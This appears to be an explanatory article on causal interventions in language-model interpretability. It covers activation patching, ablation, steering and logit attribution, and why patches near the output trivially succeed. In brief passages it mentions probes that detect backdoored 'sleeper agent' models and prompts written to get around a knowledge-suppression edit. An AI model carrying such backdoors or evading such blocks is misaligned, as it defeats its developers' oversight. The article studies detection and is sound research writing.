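# What causal interventions near a neural network's output do and do not prove

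## Intervention experiments and the claims they are used to support

An intervention experiment on a neural network changes something inside the network while it runs and records what happens to the output. The change is usually made to an activation, one of the vectors of numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use these experiments to locate the layer where a language model recalls a fact, the components that carry out a task, or the direction in activation space that controls whether the model refuses a request. The experiments rely on a principle from causal inference that if changing X changes Y while everything else stays fixed, then X has an effect on Y.

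That much is sound, but a network has many places where an intervention will change the answer, and it does the relevant computation in only some of them. The distinction matters most when someone plans to act on the result, for instance by editing one layer to delete dangerous knowledge or by relying on an internal monitor to catch deception.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. It then keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream at that position. Each layer in the model's stack computes updates and adds them to these vectors.

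The updates come from two kinds of component. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head, at each position, computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and copies in a weighted mix of what their vectors contain. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) treats every position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole step as

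$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$. (The formula leaves out a rescaling called layer normalisation.) Since layers only ever add, the final vector at a position is the original token vector plus the sum of every update written there.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, above "of". If it predicts correctly, "Paris" has the highest logit there.

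In between, the model must combine "Eiffel" with "Tower", get from the landmark to its city, and move information about either the landmark or the city to the last position. Only attention can move information between positions, because MLP layers process each position separately. The architecture doesn't fix the order of these operations or the layers where they occur.

### Patching, ablation and steering

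Activation patching copies an activation vector from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the first, the model processes a donor prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. In the second, the model processes a recipient prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and answers Rome. In the third, the model processes the recipient prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation at one chosen site with the saved one and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the model now answers Paris, the copied activation was enough to change the answer.

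*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer open-weight model from Meta. The model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the last of which is "um". The researchers replaced the residual-stream vector at "um" in layer 20 with the one at "Tower" in the same layer, and the model's output changed from Rome to Paris. This experiment replaced a whole residual-stream vector, while others patch the output of a single attention head or MLP layer, or only the part of a vector that lies along one direction.

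The choice of prompts determines what a patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark, while swapping the English sentence for an Italian one traces how it handles the language. Patching does not detect processing that both prompts share. For example, a pair of prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden will reveal components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that make the model predict a country in both cases.

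The choice of donor prompt also matters. Putting the Eiffel vector into the Colosseum run tests whether the vector is sufficient to produce the answer "Paris". Putting the Colosseum vector into the Eiffel run tests whether the original vector was necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that the two tests can disagree completely. If an answer requires both components A and B, restoring only one has no effect, but breaking either one destroys the answer. If either component is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, but breaking only one has no effect. Real models have this second kind of redundancy. When researchers disable certain attention heads that copy a name to the output, other heads partly compensate.

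Ablation needs no donor. The researcher sets a component's contribution to zero, such as the output of one MLP layer at "Tower", and measures how far the score for Paris falls. Ablation is less specific than patching because the same activations may also encode that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a place, and ablation removes all of that along with the information about the landmark. Zero also has no special meaning in the network, so many researchers instead use the component's average over a dataset or its value on another input.

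Steering adds a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

Researchers often compute $v$ as the average activation on prompts with some property minus the average on prompts without it. With a single pair of prompts, $v = h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{recipient}}$ and $\alpha = 1$, steering the recipient at one site is the same as patching it. Steering differs from patching when the researcher applies the same $v$ to other prompts, or raises $\alpha$ until the resulting activation is larger than any the network would produce by itself.

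### How much of the answer came across

Checking whether the output flips from "Rome" to "Paris" is a coarse measurement. Most studies instead use the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

| Run | Paris | Rome | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor (Eiffel Tower) | 18 | 13 | +5 |
| Recipient (Colosseum) | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| Patched recipient | 15 | 14 | +1 |

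The recovered fraction expresses the patch's effect as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}} = \frac{1-(-3)}{5-(-3)} = \frac{4}{8} = 0.5.$$

This patch closed half the gap, which was enough to change the answer, since with these numbers the answer changes once the fraction passes 3/8. A description of this run could correctly state both that the model now outputs Paris and that half the effect is still missing.

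Logit differences suit transformers because the final vector is a sum. Apart from the last normalisation, each component that writes to the last position adds its own amount to the difference, and the researcher can read that amount off. Probabilities are harder to interpret because the same change in the logit difference can change them by very different amounts. If Paris and Rome are the only options, raising the difference by 2 takes the probability of Paris from about 5% to 27% when the difference starts at −3, but from 95% to 99% when it starts at +3.

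The recovered fraction can also be less than 0 or greater than 1. If the patched difference were +7, the formula would give 1.25, and if it were −5, it would give −0.25. Barez and colleagues warn about both cases and about denominators close to zero. For example, if donor and recipient differ by only 0.1, a shift of 0.3 counts as a recovery of 300%.

A subtler problem is that the difference can rise even when nothing in the patch favours Paris. For example, a patch might leave Paris's logit at 12 but damage the model enough to lower Rome's from 15 to 12.5. The difference then goes from −3 to −0.5, and the recovered fraction is 0.31. Heimersheim and Nanda identify this as a false positive of the measure and recommend checking the two answers separately, which takes almost no extra work because the logits are already available.

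### Reading information out and changing it

The older way to study activations was to train a classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a model's internal representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). For example, one could collect the layer-20 vectors for a few hundred landmarks, label each with its country, and fit a linear classifier. If the classifier correctly predicts the country of landmarks it wasn't trained on, the country can be read from layer 20.

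Decoding a property from a layer's activations with a probe does not show that later layers read it. The residual stream accumulates everything that earlier components wrote, including information that no later component reads. A flexible enough probe may even compute the property itself. Barez and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real labels. This corrects for an over-flexible probe but does not show whether the model uses the information.

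An intervention goes at that question directly, which is why researchers welcomed it. One method, amnesic probing, starts from the probe and turns it into an ablation. If $w$ is the direction a linear probe has learned, the researcher removes that direction from the activation,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and lets the model carry on. If performance drops, something downstream depended on what was lost. If it doesn't, the model may have had a second copy.

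Recent experiments confirm that the gap between what can be read from a network's activations and what the network uses occurs in practice. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers broke the probe down with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They ranked those directions, or features, once by how heavily the probe weighted them and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while ablating equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and random sets 1%. When the researchers chose features on one half of the data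 and tested them on the other, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%, a much narrower contrast. The comparison also favours the shared features because they were selected partly for their estimated influence on the answer. The low flip rate for the probe-only features is therefore more informative than the higher rate for the shared ones.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) also reports that ordinary least-squares probes in a toy transformer decoded their target, but intervening along the probes' directions did not have the matching effect, even with exhaustive data.

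There are good reasons to prefer interventions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates probing as weak causal evidence and patching and ablation as strong. It also says the stronger methods provide "definitive evidence that a component is a functional driver of the model's output". That phrase can mean several things, and patching supports some of them much better than others.

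### Five claims, and what one patch supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims with a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention, and counterfactuals about a particular case, and evidence from one rung does not license claims on the next. Patching sits on the middle rung. But studies with the same kind of patching evidence still draw conclusions of very different strength:

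1. Changing this site can change the output.
2. The site carries information the network uses when it runs normally.
3. The computation happens here.
4. The account predicts behaviour on new inputs and under new interventions.
5. A safety decision can rest on it.

The order reflects how much each claim usually requires, but the claims don't strictly imply one another. For example, a steering vector might work reliably on new prompts even if the network computes nothing of interest where the researcher adds it. Papers often don't state which claim they are making or what it assumes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that they should.

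The Llama experiment establishes the first claim for one pair of prompts. Overwriting the vector at "um" in layer 20 can change the model's output from "Rome" to "Paris".

Lincroft and colleagues also take it as evidence that the patch reveals what the model uses, not just what it represents. They add that it doesn't show that the information is stored only at that site, or that the site matters for other prompts. Even so, one patch seems too little evidence that the model uses the information. In the ordinary Eiffel run, the last position may already have received the relevant information before layer 20, in which case the model could output Paris without this vector. A transplanted vector can also act through a dormant pathway, which can affect the output but normally carries no relevant signal. Swapping donor and recipient would help. If the model still outputs Paris when the Colosseum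 vector is patched into the Eiffel run, it either didn't need the original vector or had another source for the same information. If it no longer outputs Paris, the cause could still be that the new vector made Rome more likely, so a neutral replacement, such as an average over many landmarks, is a better test.

A successful patch at layer 20 does not show that the computation happens there, because a residual-stream vector contains the accumulated output of all the layers below it, and the patch transfers all of it. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, patching the vectors of all the landmark's tokens before the first layer makes the patched run identical to the donor run. The recovered fraction is then exactly 1, yet nobody would conclude that the model looks up the city before its first layer. Patching the final vector at the last position also guarantees the donor's answer,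 because only the unembedding remains. Between these extremes, at layer 20, the vector may already contain the city, or it may only identify the landmark and leave the lookup to later layers. Lincroft and colleagues applied the unembedding directly to the layer-20 vector at "Tower" and found "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, which suggests that some of the lookup had happened by then. But this method only reads the vector, so it has the same weakness as a probe.

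The same problem affects smaller components. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy model, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back. Restoring the head's output alone does not, because the "Peace" vector is still wrong. Someone who ran only these two patches would wrongly attribute the prediction entirely to the neuron.

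For the fourth claim, the obvious requirement is more prompts: other landmarks, other wordings, other languages. New interventions are just as important, and here single patches have a blind spot that Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out exactly. Let site A feed site B, and summarise their activations by two numbers, $a$ and $b$, where $a_0$ is A's value in the unpatched run. Patching A makes B recompute; if the connection is linear, the pair moves along the line $b = ma + c$. Patching B leaves A at $a_0$. Every single-site experiment therefore lands on one of two lines. Now take any account $f(a,b)$ of how the output depends on the two sites, and add a term:

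$$f(a,b) + \lambda\,(a-a_0)(b-ma-c).$$

The extra term is zero when only one site changes, so the old and new accounts fit all the single-site data equally well. They differ when both sites change independently. If patching B raises the logit difference by 0.5, it may or may not have the same effect once A has changed.

One component's effect sometimes depends very little on another's. Kadu and colleagues ran the missing double interventions on two attention heads in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The heads belong to a circuit that completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria fixed in advance, also found small changes. Kadu and colleagues regard the result as exploratory,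 and it concerns a single connection. Still, the test takes little enough compute to run wherever an explanation combines effects that researchers measured one at a time.

The evidence a safety decision needs depends on the decision. An alarm may need only a probe that can read the relevant information in the cases where it will be used, even if the probe doesn't reveal any mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe simple linear probes that detected hidden backdoor behaviour in specially trained "sleeper agent" models with an AUROC above 0.99, where 1 means perfect separation of triggered from untriggered inputs. Deletion requires far more evidence. Suppose the fact were hazardous, instead of the address of a monument, and a developer proposed to suppress it by overwriting the vector at layer 20. The developer would need evidence, which a patch on one pair of prompts doesn't provide, that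 the fact stays suppressed when a user rephrases the question, asks in another language, or writes a prompt designed to get around the block.

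## What is guaranteed when the intervention is close to the output

A transformer computes its scores for the next token from a single vector, the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Call that vector $h_L$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Then

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L),$$

where norm is the final normalisation. Suppose an experimenter overwrites the recipient's $h_L$ with the donor's. The right-hand side is now the same as in the donor run, so every logit equals the donor's logit and the recovered fraction is exactly 1.

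This argument does not depend on the weights, so it holds for a trained model, a model with random weights, and a model that gets the task wrong.

If two prompts have the same length, copying the donor's vectors at every position guarantees the donor's output, whatever the layer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) gives the attention update at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ as $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(I^{(1,\ell)},\dots,I^{(i,\ell)}\big)$, where $I^{(i,\ell)}$ is the vector entering that layer at that position. Each layer therefore uses only the vectors that the previous layer produced at the current and earlier positions. If the experimenter copies the donor's vectors at every position into layer 5, that layer and every later one compute what they computed in the donor run, and the run ends with the donor's logits. A depth sweep that patches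 all positions therefore scores 1 at every layer. An experiment is informative only if it leaves some of the recipient's vectors in place at a layer where they can still affect the answer.

### The two ends of a depth curve

A common experiment patches one position after each layer in turn and plots the recovered fraction against depth. For the last position, both ends of the curve are usually known in advance. Two prompts of equal length that both end in "is in" have the same vector at the last position before the first layer, so copying it changes nothing and the fraction is 0. After the last layer, the fraction is 1. The curve must get from 0 to 1 somewhere in between, even in an untrained network. High values in late layers are therefore not evidence that those layers do anything in particular, and picking the "best layer" from such a curve may just select the last one. The informative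 parts are the depth at which the curve rises, how many layers the rise takes, and what the model outputs when patched at the layers in between.

Curves for earlier positions run in the opposite direction. If the prompts differ in a single token, copying that token's vector before the first layer turns the recipient's run into the donor's, so the fraction starts at 1. After the last layer, the next-token logits don't depend on that position, so the fraction ends at 0. Plotted together, the two curves give the familiar picture of information moving from the subject of a sentence to its end somewhere in the middle layers, but the architecture alone determines where each curve starts and ends.

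Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, found a way to interpret the middle of the curve. Their prompts state a rule ("if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat"), give eight examples and end with a number. The recipient has the standard rule and a number above 5, so its answer is "dog". One of the donors has the rule swapped and a number that fails the test, so its answer is also "dog". A patch that only copied this donor's answer would leave the recipient's answer as "dog". In Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer Google model, patching the last position at layers 20 to 22 changed the answer to "cat" in 97% to 100% of cases. The copied vector must have carried something like "the condition is false", and the recipient's later layers then applied the recipient's own rule to it.

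At layer 23 this effect vanished, and from there on patches delivered the donor's answer word. For example, a donor with the swapped rule and a true condition, whose answer is "cat", had produced no changes at layers 20 to 22 but now produced "cat" in 99% of cases. In every network, patches close enough to the output must deliver the donor's answer, but the layer where this begins depends on the model. In Qwen3-8B it was layer 30 of 36. An ordinary recovered fraction could not have revealed the earlier effect, because its denominator is close to zero when the donor and recipient have the same answer.

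The same study's evidence for where the model evaluates the condition is weaker. Patching at the number's position changed the answer most often at layers 14 and 15 (83% and 75% of cases) and not at all by layer 20. Thavarasa and Sukumar infer that the model tests the condition at the number and later moves the result. But the donor differs from the recipient only in that digit, so a vector that encoded just the digit 3 would change the answer as effectively as one that encoded the outcome of the test.

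Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, had earlier obtained hybrid answers of this kind on retrieval tasks. They copied a mid-layer vector from one prompt into a second prompt with a different question and context. The model then answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's context, assigning that answer more than 80% of the normalised probability. This answer can differ from the outputs of both unpatched runs, so the later layers must have combined information from both prompts.

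### A push along the output direction

Steering close to the output has its own near-certainty, and three coordinates are enough to show it. Let $d$ be the row of the unembedding for answer A minus the row for answer B, so that, leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the logit difference is $d \cdot h$. Take

$$d = (1,-1,0), \qquad h = (0,3,5), \qquad d\cdot h = -3.$$

The model answers B. Suppose the third coordinate holds what the network has worked out about the task, for instance which rule applies. Now add 4 units along $d$. The unit vector in that direction is $d/\sqrt2$, so the addition is $(2.83,-2.83,0)$ and

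$$h' = (2.83,\ 0.17,\ 5), \qquad d\cdot h' = 2.66.$$

The logit difference has risen by $4\sqrt2 = 5.66$ and the model answers A. The third coordinate is still 5, and nothing the network had computed about the task has changed. Someone who looked only at the answers might still report having found a direction that controls the task.

A push of strength $\alpha$ along $d$ raises the logit difference by $\alpha\lVert d\rVert$, whatever the hidden state $h$ is. In this example, any push above 2.12 units flips the answer. Because the same vector has the same effect on every prompt, generalisation across prompts doesn't rule out this explanation. An experimenter can build such a vector for any pair of tokens, even in a random network, by subtracting one row of the unembedding matrix from another. A steering result from a late layer therefore needs to be compared with the effect of a push of the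 same size along the output direction.

Steering at an earlier layer only partly removes the problem. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a vector added ten layers from the end still reaches the unembedding, along with whatever those ten layers add in response. Its direct effect on the logits remains part of the total effect unless a later component cancels it.

### What the final normalisation changes

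Many current models use RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then rescales each coordinate by a learned gain. With all gains set to 1, the example becomes

$$\frac{-3}{3.37} = -0.89 \quad\text{before the push,}\qquad \frac{2.66}{3.32} = 0.80 \quad\text{after it.}$$

The rise is now 1.69 instead of 5.66, but the answer flips at exactly the same strength, because dividing by a positive number cannot change a sign. (Learned gains only alter $d$. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, which again amounts to a different $d$, and may add a constant.)

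With a stronger push of 20 units, the unnormalised difference is 25.3, but the normalised difference is only 2.34, close to its ceiling of 2.45. The push also inflates the divisor, so the value of the third coordinate that reaches the unembedding falls from 1.49 to 0.46. The task content is intact in the residual stream, but the unembedding receives less than a third as much of it as before, and the scores of tokens that depended on it will fall relative to others. Strengthening a steering vector can therefore damage the rest of the output while adding little further to the difference it targets.

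Normalisation also makes it less clear which direction corresponds to an answer. At $h = (0,3,5)$ the normalised difference grows fastest along $(1,-0.74,0.44)$, which has a component on the task coordinate. This gradient is exactly perpendicular to $h$, because normalisation cancels any change in the length of $h$ alone. Mazaheri (2026) points out in *Gathered, Not Admitted* that projecting the gradient out of an activation therefore removes nothing, since the activation has no component along it. An ablation has to use the fixed direction instead.

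### One edit, one token

A single edit after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt, changes the scores for the first generated token. To produce the second token, the model processes the first one at a new position, where its attention heads use keys and values from the earlier positions. The model computed those keys and values from the vectors that entered each layer, and the output of the last layer never enters another. The edit can therefore affect the second token only through the choice of the first. If it makes a reply begin with "Sure" instead of "I", the rest may be completely different, but the unedited network generates all of it. An edit several layers earlier can also affect later tokens through the keys and values it changes.

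One opening word can have a large indirect effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single steering vector for mathematical problem solving, with all the model's weights frozen. Adding the vector at every position after the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised mean accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the improvement from full fine-tuning. This result might suggest that the last layer has an important role in reasoning.

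The researchers multiplied the vector by the unembedding matrix and found that the best-aligned token was "To". The vector also had its largest effects on the probability of "To", mostly at the first generated position. They then appended "To" to each prompt and ran the unsteered model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, roughly three quarters of the vector's gain. So most of the gain came from starting the answer with a useful word, after which the ordinary network solved the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer gain was smaller and the word the vector promoted was "Step". With greedy decoding, adding that word to the prompt worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector also changes the output at later positions, where this is unhelpful.

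A second experiment in the study separates a vector's direct effect on the output from its effect through the final layer's computation. A vector trained for the penultimate layer of the Qwen model raised accuracy more than the last-layer vector did. When Sinii and colleagues added the same vector after the final layer instead of before it, accuracy dropped, and the remaining gain was comparable to that of the last-layer vector. The drop measures how much the final layer's processing of the vector contributed, and further tests traced most of that contribution to the layer's MLP.

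### When the donor's own answer is the wrong prediction

Mazaheri applied the hybrid-answer idea at different depths in a much larger model, the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt contains a table that assigns a letter to each of four languages. It also contains a three-sentence passage and asks which letter corresponds to the passage's language. The donor and recipient prompts have different tables. Suppose the recipient's passage is Japanese and its table gives K for Japanese and Z for Turkish, while the donor's passage is Turkish and its table gives M for Turkish. Copying the donor's answer would favour M. If the patch instead carries the language, and the recipient's later layers look it up in the recipient's table, the answer is Z.

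The design is meant to keep the predicted symbol, Z, out of the donor's prompt, but in a check of 60 pairs, Z matched the donor's own answer in 8. The design still makes good use of the final-layer identity. A patch after the last layer produces the donor's logits, which should not favour Z. Apart from coincidental matches, the effect therefore has to fall back to about zero at the end of the network, whereas an ordinary curve has to reach 1.

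The model chose among four symbols. Mazaheri scored each patch by the share of trials in which the model chose the predicted symbol, minus the average share for the two symbols that were neither predicted nor correct. Without the subtraction, a patch that broke the model would look successful, because a model guessing at random picks the predicted symbol a quarter of the time. In one earlier run, Mazaheri compared patched results with unpatched ones instead and got six confident false positives. The table shows the results over three pairings of donors and recipients, with patches at the last twelve tokens of the question.

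| Layer patched | Predicted symbol minus distractors | Accuracy on the recipient's question |
|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | no detectable effect | 0.91–0.93 |
| 36 | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 39 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 42 | 0.32 to 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 45 | 0.23 to 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 48–57 | 0.14 to 0.32 | 0.17–0.21 |

Mazaheri treats only layers 36 to 42 as interpretable. Patching at layer 48 lowers accuracy from 0.920 to 0.19, and Mazaheri thinks deeper patches replace the late computation wholesale. On a second model, the 62-layer gemma-4-31B-it, patching at layer 37 gave effects of 0.11 to 0.17 with accuracy around 0.75. At layer 40, the effect rose to between 0.55 and 0.65 while accuracy fell to between 0.09 and 0.15. Mazaheri calls this the largest signal of wholesale copying in the study.

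The numbers at layer 40 don't fit that reading well. Accuracy here is how often the model still gives the recipient's original answer, so a perfect patch would reduce it to zero. Random guessing would give 0.25, well above what Mazaheri measured. Solving for the individual shares gives roughly 65% to 74% of trials for the predicted symbol and about 10% for each distractor. Copying the donor's answer would produce these shares only if that answer was usually the predicted symbol, and in the check on Qwen it was in 8 of 60 pairs. More likely, layer 40 still carried information about the language, and later layers looked the language up in the recipient's table. Repeating the gemma-4 analysis without the pairs where the donor's answer is the predicted symbol would test this. On Qwen, excluding those pairs barely changed the predicted symbol's share at layers 39 and 48 but cut it from 0.367 to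 0.288 at layer 57, where the identity would lead us to expect copying.

None of this weakens the result at layer 39. The same arithmetic gives about 39% predicted answers, 55% original answers and under 3% for each distractor, so when the patch changed the answer, it usually changed it to the predicted one. But the effect depended on how many positions were patched. When only the final token was patched, the predicted symbol's score rose relative to the distractors' scores, but any change in how often the model chose it was within noise.

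Mazaheri's results also help explain the flat early part of the curve. After patching layers 33 to 45, Mazaheri checked for the donor's language at a fixed set of later layers. The value copied in at layer 33 had disappeared, but about half of the effect survived from layer 36 and practically all of it from layer 39. The recipient's passage was still in the context, so later layers could have read it again and restored the original language. Mazaheri prefers this explanation but did not test it by hiding the passage. Whether or not it is right, a curve can stay low because the information has not arrived yet or because the network overwrites the patched value, and the depth at which the curve rises depends on both.

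### Rereading a published late-layer curve

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked why models often use a word that the prompt forbids, such as "Paris" when the prompt asks for the capital of France. Rana ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the prohibition, copied the residual stream from the unrestricted run into the restricted one at each layer, and measured the change in the forbidden word's probability. The change was negative up to layer 22, almost zero at layer 23, and positive from layer 24 to layer 27. Rana concluded that layers 23 to 27 are causally responsible for the violations.

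The claim is about the last five of the model's 28 layers, which are layers 23 to 27 when counting from 0. A patch after layer 27 reproduces the unrestricted run, where the forbidden word is more probable. The curve therefore has to end above zero in any model on which the prohibition has its intended effect. Since the curve starts below zero, it has to cross zero somewhere, and only the location of the crossing could be evidence about these layers.

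The identity also predicts the height of the last point, and the published numbers don't match it. Rana used prompts on which the unrestricted model gave the forbidden word a probability of at least 0.8. With the prohibition in place, the model produced the word in about 46% of samples from prompts in that range. Copying the final vector should therefore raise the probability by roughly 0.34 or more, but the reported increase was at most 0.07. Sampling settings and slightly different sets of prompts make this comparison inexact, but hardly by a factor of five, so the code probably did not perform the patch that the paper describes. One possible cause is that the prohibition makes one prompt a sentence longer, so copying vectors by position number would put them over the wrong words.

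Every patch in the study replaced the whole residual stream. Rana suggests patching single attention heads or MLP neurons to locate responsibility more precisely. This would also remove the guarantee of success, even in the last layer, because replacing what one component adds to the stream leaves the rest of the sum as it was in the recipient.

Rana's evidence implicating the late MLPs in particular comes from a measurement that involved no patching. Rana applied the unembedding to the residual stream before and after each component and recorded the change in the forbidden word's probability. At layer 27, the MLP raised that probability by 0.39 when the model broke the prohibition and by 0.10 when the model obeyed. Because these are changes in probability, the ratio of nearly four does not mean that the MLP raised the word's logit by four times as much.

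### Direct logit attribution

A more common way to credit components works in logits. Direct logit attribution divides the final logit difference among the components that wrote to the last position. The final vector is a sum of their outputs, $h_L = \sum_c o_c$, so

$$d\cdot\mathrm{norm}(h_L) = \sum_c \frac{d\cdot o_c}{r},$$

where $r$ is the root mean square of the whole vector. Each term is one component's direct contribution, and the terms add up exactly as long as $r$ keeps its value from the original run.

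This accounting is correct, but it doesn't predict what happens when a component is removed, because $r$ would change too. In the earlier example, suppose one head wrote the $(0,0,5)$ part of $h = (0,3,5)$. Its direct contribution to the difference between A and B is zero, but removing it lowers the divisor from 3.37 to 1.73, so the normalised difference goes from −0.89 to −1.73. The head therefore roughly halves the model's preference for B when it is present.

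More serious errors come from components that respond to each other. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied a four-layer transformer in which a head in the first layer writes a vector to the residual stream and six heads in the third layer erase about 90% of it. Hiding the first head's output from the value inputs of the later heads stopped the erasure, so the later heads were reacting to that output. Direct logit attribution still credits the first head with everything it wrote, and the erasing heads with a contribution of the opposite sign.

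Dao and colleagues picked four prompts on which this goes visibly wrong. For example, the model continues "I went to university at Michigan" with "State", and the first head gets a substantial positive score for that choice. But replacing the head's input with unrelated text barely changes the score, so the head was not responding to "Michigan". Over about 30,000 positions, the first head's scores had a correlation of −0.716 with the scores of the part of the later heads' output that depended on it. The four prompts show that a high score for an early component needs checking with an intervention, but not how common the problem is, because they were hand-picked and tested on a small model.

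Backup behaviour also makes a component's direct contribution differ from the effect of ablating it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that later components make up about 70% of what a disabled one contributed. Ablating a head that directly contributes +2 to the logit difference would then lower that difference by only about 0.6. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the head's direct contribution and the second measures the net effect of removing it after later components compensate.

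Mazaheri measured a related gap at layer 39 using a lens that expresses an intermediate vector in vocabulary tokens. The lens approximates the average effect of the remaining layers with a linear map, then applies the unembedding. Patching the whole residual stream, the attention output or one head's part of that output moved the lens reading toward the donor's language by amounts within 12% of one another. However, the patches' effects on the predicted answer's lead over the distractors were 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35, respectively. The residual-stream patch made the model switch to the predicted answer in 29 of 80 pairs, while the attention patch did so in 1. The lens reading was therefore a poor measure of influence on the output here, even though it is expressed in vocabulary tokens.

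### Good uses of a late intervention

The simplest use of the last-layer patch is to test the code. The patch should reproduce the donor's logits up to rounding error, and so should patching every position at any layer when the two prompts are equally long. If either check fails, the experimenter has patched the wrong position, the wrong tensor or the wrong run. Without these checks, such mistakes can go unnoticed, as Rana's curve shows.

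If a curve reaches 1 well before the last layer, copying the last position's vector at that layer is enough to reproduce the donor's logits. The layers above then don't need anything from the other positions that distinguishes donor from recipient, so any such information the logits depend on has reached the last position by that layer. The curve doesn't show when the transfer began, which components performed it, or where the network computed the information.

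A low recovered fraction late in the network can be more informative than a high one. If copying the activation at the last position five layers from the end recovers only 20% of the logit difference, the last five layers must still be moving information from the recipient's context or responding to it, because the fraction would be 1 if they no longer depended on that context. This result narrows down which layers and positions to examine next.

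Attribution is easier close to the output. No later layer can erase or compensate for what the last layer's MLP writes, so apart from the change in $r$, its direct contribution is its whole effect on the next token. If the goal is to change behaviour, a late edit that does so is successful regardless of why it works. The vector trained by Sinii and colleagues roughly doubled a model's accuracy on mathematics, though a developer could get most of that gain by adding one word to the prompt.

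## Telling a changed computation from a push on the answer tokens

A steering vector that changes a model's answer may have changed something the model infers, such as which rule applies or what the user wants, or it may only have raised one answer's score. Both can produce the same success rate, so an experimenter needs comparisons in which the two would give different results.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran most of these comparisons on a single task. A language-model agent acts by writing the name of a tool, such as "send_email", followed by its arguments. For each tool, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the last prompt token over two requests that needed that tool. To steer from tool A to tool B, they subtracted A's average from B's and added 0.7 times the difference at the last prompt token of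 a new request that needed A. The prompt already contained the start of the call, so the next thing the model wrote was the tool's name.

A list of 15 tools gives 210 ordered pairs. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering after the last layer produced the target's full name in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs. On real APIs with newly worded requests, the rate with steering was 31% to 53%.

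These are last-layer results, where a strong enough push along the output direction is bound to change the answer, so they don't yet show anything about how the models choose tools. An edit after the last layer affects only the first generated token, and four of the tool names begin with "get", so at most 165 of the 210 pairs could switch. The three strongest models switched 161 to 163 pairs, close to the limit expected from such a push.

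### Random vectors and the output direction

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and position. It tests whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. In the tool experiment, random vectors switched at most three of the 210 pairs at any layer, about as many as switched without steering.

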